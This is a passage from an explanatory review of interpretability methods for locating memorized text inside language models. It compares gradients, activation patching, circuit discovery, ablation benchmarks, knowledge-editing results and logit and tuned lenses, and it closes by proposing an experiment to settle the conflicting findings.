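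Many published findings fit this mechanism. Layer 1 resembles the attention head in GPT-Neo 125M that attends to rare words and might supply a signature of the paragraph. Layer 2 resembles the lower layers of GPT-2, where the last word of an idiom rises to the top of the ranking, and layer 3 resembles the upper layers, where that word's probability increases. In GPT-2 medium, disabling parts of the lower MLPs often changed the predicted word, while disabling parts of the upper MLPs mostly made it less probable. Dentan and colleagues propose that short-range attention in the last layers of Pythia 12B controls the exact decoding of memorized tokens, and layer 3 could also do this.

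The result for upper attention seems not to fit, because the model still predicts "milk" when layer 3 is removed. But suppose ordinary English favors "wine" by 1.5 points. The complete model still predicts "milk", with a lead of 1.5 points and a probability of 0.82. Without layer 3, "milk" trails by 0.5 points and its probability falls to 0.38, so recall now needs the upper layer, even though the three gradients are the same as before.

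Gradients can also change when the model's behavior doesn't. If w₁ were 10 and w₂ were 0.1, every read-out and every ablation would give the same result as before, but the gradients would be 0.3, 30 and 1. Similarly, dividing an attention head's value matrix by ten and multiplying its output matrix by ten leaves the head's output unchanged but makes the value matrix's gradient ten times as large. This matters for GPT-Neo, where a value matrix stood out. In the toy model, multiplying each gradient by its weight removes the problem, giving 3, 3 and 2 in both versions.

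The example shows that the published findings can be compatible, but not that real models recall text this way. Real models have many parallel paths, and the studies used different models and texts. Better evidence comes from work that applied several methods to the same model, or that tested the methods on memories whose location was known.

### Patching in GPT-Neo

Stoehr and colleagues made one such comparison in the appendix to their gradient study. They took 50 memorized paragraphs and replaced one token in each prompt, choosing the token whose replacement changed the continuation most. They then copied activations at that position between the original and altered prompts, in both directions. For each component, they measured how much this changed the loss on the first continuation token that the replacement had altered.

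Stoehr and colleagues report that patching identified different components from those the gradients highlighted, but they write in their discussion of limitations that their methods point to similar components. Both descriptions could be fair if the components are different but close together. For example, when they computed gradients for the activations at the replaced token, the keys and queries in layer 2 (counting from 0) stood out, just above the "memorization head" in layer 1.

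The two methods should disagree somewhat because they cover different parts of the recitation. A parameter gradient combines a weight's effects at every position and on all 50 tokens of the continuation, whereas the patching test changes one position and measures the effect on one token. If the test replaces "email" in the newsletter notice, it does not measure the contribution of a head that reads "Washington" at that word's own position, even if recitation depends on it.

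### Starting a recitation and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (June 2025), Ilya Lasy, Peter Knees and Stefan Woltran used patching to separate the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that trigger a recitation from those that sustain it. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between heads and MLPs that account for most of a behavior. The model has about 32,500 such connections.

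They began with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recites in full from a 50-token prompt, and shortened each prompt until the model no longer recited the passage correctly. One shortened prompt introduces Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer. The memorized article continues with a full stop, but the model now predicts "who".

To find the trigger, they paired each of these prompts with a similar one that came from text the model hadn't memorized but that did lead it to predict the required token. They then searched for the connections through which activations from the second prompt could make the model predict that token on the first. To find what sustains a recitation, they compared the prompt followed by the memorized token with the same prompt followed by the model's own choice.

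A circuit of 141 connections reproduced 95% of the trigger effect, and a circuit of only 14 reproduced 98% of the sustaining effect. Patching the trigger circuit also disrupted recitations that had already started, reducing the model's accuracy on the next memorized token from 97% to 13%, as much as patching every connection did. The 14 sustaining connections produced only 41% of the trigger effect. A larger sustaining circuit of 141 connections produced 73%, so circuit size can't fully explain why the sustaining circuit transferred less well than the trigger circuit.

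Lasy, Knees and Woltran report the size of each circuit but not the layers it occupies, so their results don't show whether the trigger is in the lower layers, near the rare-word head, and the sustaining circuit in the upper ones. The results suggest that a compact, easily disrupted trigger may retrieve text stored throughout the model. This would also explain why unlearning in GPT-Neo stopped some prompts from retrieving the text but left much of it recoverable through others.

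The trigger circuit may be less specific to memory than its name implies. In the fencer example, the activations that produce the full stop come from an unmemorized biography of a sprinter. The circuit might simply help the model decide whether to end a sentence. Testing it on equally uncertain choices in unmemorized text would show whether it has a special role in recall.

The results also depended on what replaced the original activations. With activations from the paired prompts, the trigger circuit gave the memorized token a 4.1-point lead over the model's usual prediction. The lead was 1.0 with zeros and about 2.3 with average activations. The sustaining circuit failed completely with zeros or averages, and the model almost never produced either of the tokens being compared. Lasy, Knees and Woltran attribute this to activations that are too unlike those the model normally processes.

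This is a reason to be careful when comparing the ablation studies of recall, since each replaced the original activity with something different. They might have identified different layers even on the same model and text.

### Tests with known locations

It is hard to tell which method is right when nobody knows where a text is stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They used 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model and randomly selected 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons across all layers. Each neuron adds a vector to the MLP's output, and they trained only the selected neurons' vectors until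 the model had memorized the sentence. They then checked how many of those neurons each localization method could find.

In their second test, Chang and colleagues used text that the models had memorized in ordinary training, with 500 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 100 for GPT-2 XL. They switched off the neurons that each method selected for a given sequence. A good selection should make the model forget that sequence but not the others. To check this, they gave the model the true text up to each point and measured the share of next tokens it predicted correctly.

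They compared five methods. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and records the change in loss. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the neurons' activity rises from zero to its normal level. Activations simply measures how much each neuron adds to the residual stream. Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from methods for shrinking networks, learn which neurons the model can lose together while still reciting the text. These are the results for Pythia 2.8B:

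| Method | Injected neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target text | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-Out | 10.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Activations | 7.8% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

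In the injection test shown here, Chang and colleagues trained 1% of the neurons and each method selected 1%. In the other test, each method selected 0.5% of the neurons to switch off. Every method did much better than chance, so all detect something about where a text is stored. But even the best found little more than a third of the injected neurons. The methods that erased the target most effectively also did the most damage to other memorized texts. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons selected for one mailing address often disrupted other addresses. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use some of the same neurons for related texts.

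The gradient method and single-neuron ablation had similar scores but may have chosen different neurons. Both score neurons individually, and Chang and colleagues think this is why both did worse than the methods that learn to remove many neurons together. If either of two neurons is enough to make "milk" the top prediction, removing one changes little, but removing both destroys recall. Experiments that disable one layer or one head at a time can miss such backups too.

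The benchmarks provide less evidence about depth. In the main results, each method was restricted to the same percentage of neurons in every layer, so these results don't test whether it can identify which layers matter more. Without that restriction, the methods found fewer of the injected neurons. Their scores may therefore be less reliable for comparing layers, which a layer profile requires, than for comparing neurons within a layer.

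One experiment that did compare layers was by Chang and colleagues, who used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL and switched them off. Choosing neurons from across 47 of the 48 layers erased the target text more effectively than choosing them all from any single layer except the first. Removing neurons from the first layer also badly damaged the model's recall of other memorized texts. These results support the view that memorized text is spread over many layers, and give another reason to suspect that the first layer's importance isn't specific to any one text. The experiment tested only MLPs, so it can't settle the question of attention in the upper layers.

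### Why successful editing is weak evidence of location

Changing the weights that store a text should change its recitation, but changing other weights can also do this. The sparse unlearning of paragraphs in GPT-Neo seems to confirm the first point, since training a thousandth of the weights, chosen by gradient, suppressed recitation. The toy model illustrates the second. Changing w₃ from 2 to −2 gives a final lead of −1, so the model predicts "wine", but the signature and the original lead for "milk" are still there and layer 3 overrides them.

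In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found strong evidence of a similar mismatch in factual recall. They studied GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts it could recall. To locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France", they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of "Paris", which made "France" less likely, and then restored the original MLP activations in five neighboring layers at a time. If restoring them made "France" more likely again, the activations in those layers should carry the fact.

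They then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact is stored where causal tracing locates it, edits should work better there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

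These percentages slightly overstate the result, because ROME achieved on average at least 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most for fine-tuning when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing.

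Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so editing a layer that doesn't store it can still override the stored version.

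This doesn't contradict the unlearning result in GPT-Neo. Stoehr and colleagues chose weights by the gradient of the loss, so training them was unsurprisingly effective. Hase and colleagues chose locations by their activations, which have no such direct connection to the edit. A method can therefore be useful for choosing where to edit without showing where the text is stored.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with known storage locations in *LACUNA*. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on profiles of invented personal details. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to remove some of the details, and measured whether the methods had mainly changed the weights that stored those details. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect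 separation.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best existing method, suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that had been given the true location. But SimNPO scored 0.515 for location, and the informed method scored 0.915. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other personal details and prompted them repeatedly. More of the suppressed email addresses came back after SimNPO than after the informed method, although the two methods resisted recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

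Successful unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a method has found where a text is stored. This result may not apply directly to the GPT-Neo experiment, which used a different objective and changed far fewer weights. Storing a text in randomly scattered weights is also artificial, and ordinary training may concentrate the text in ways that are easier to detect.

Ablation is somewhat better evidence of where a model stores a text than fine-tuning is, because, as Chang and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can build a new response almost anywhere, while removing a neuron can only take something away. By this argument, Eichin and colleagues' ablations, which zeroed a tiny share of Pythia's weights, are better evidence of location than the unlearning in GPT-Neo. But even an ablation shows only that the model needs a part to recite the text, and that part might pass the text on without storing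 it.

### What the lenses show in early layers

Read-outs have a different weakness, since a flat early profile can mean either that the model has retrieved nothing or that the output matrix doesn't yet decode what it has retrieved. In the toy model, the logit lens gives 0.50 after layer 1, although the model has already identified the phrase and all later computation depends on that identification.

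This makes the early ranks in the idiom study uncertain. The lens is less reliable on GPT-Neo than on GPT-2, so a similar study of GPT-Neo could make recall seem to begin much later than it does.

The logit lens can make recall look too late. The tuned lens partly fixes this, but its corrections are trained to match the model's final prediction, so they can make recall look too early. In the toy model, such a correction could turn the signature directly into a lead of 3 points. The tuned lens would then give "milk" a probability of 0.95 after layer 1, before any layer has produced a lead for the word.

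The logit lens and the tuned lens are most useful together. If the tuned lens favors "milk" several layers before the logit lens does, the information needed to predict it is probably already present in those layers, but in a form the logit lens can't decode. Researchers could then alter that information and see whether the final prediction changes, since a lens can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. The tuned lens's training text also matters, because a correction fitted to ordinary text may work less well on memorized text if the model represents the two differently.

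### An experiment to decide between the positions

Testing the competing positions requires using all three methods on the same models, texts and controls. The models should include GPT-Neo 125M and 1.3B and Pythia-1B and 12B, because much of the disagreement comes from results on these four. All four were trained on the Pile, so researchers could look for passages that they all recite and idioms that they all complete. Researchers could then divide the passages into those a model can largely guess and those it has to recall.

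One control would be ordinary tokens of the same kind as the memorized ones, which the model predicts with equal confidence. For some passages, another would be a second copy of the model that had never trained on them. To limit the effects of early errors and of the model's confidence, the main measure should be the change in a token's log-odds, with the true text as the preceding context.

For every layer, researchers would compute the gradients multiplied by the weights, read out the predictions with both lenses, and ablate attention and the MLP separately. They should try more than one kind of replacement in the ablations, and ablate groups of layers as well as single ones to find layers that compensate when others are removed.

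Researchers should also check that the methods can detect which layers store a passage. One way is to train two copies of a model on new passages, updating only the lower third of the layers in one copy and only the upper third in the other. Results from a method that can't tell the two copies apart shouldn't count as evidence for either position. Gradients did poorly when Dankers and Titov ran a similar check with wrong labels.

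The positions predict different results:

| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lower layers have a special role | Ablating them harms memorized tokens more than matched controls, in large models as well as small ones |
| Upper attention has a special role | Ablating it harms memorized tokens more than matched controls, while ablating lower layers harms both about equally |
| The layers depend on the text | Guessed and recalled passages have different profiles within the same model |
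| The layers depend on the model | The same passage has different profiles in different models |
| One mechanism explains the conflicting profiles | For the same tokens, gradients are largest in the lower layers while the logit lens shows most of the rise in the upper ones |

More than one of these could be true. An effect in the upper layers also would not show whether they store the text or only pass it on. To find out, researchers could replace the upper layers' attention weights with those from the copy that was not trained on the passage. If the model still reproduced the passage, those layers would be needed only to move information, as they ordinarily do, and the text would have to be stored elsewhere.
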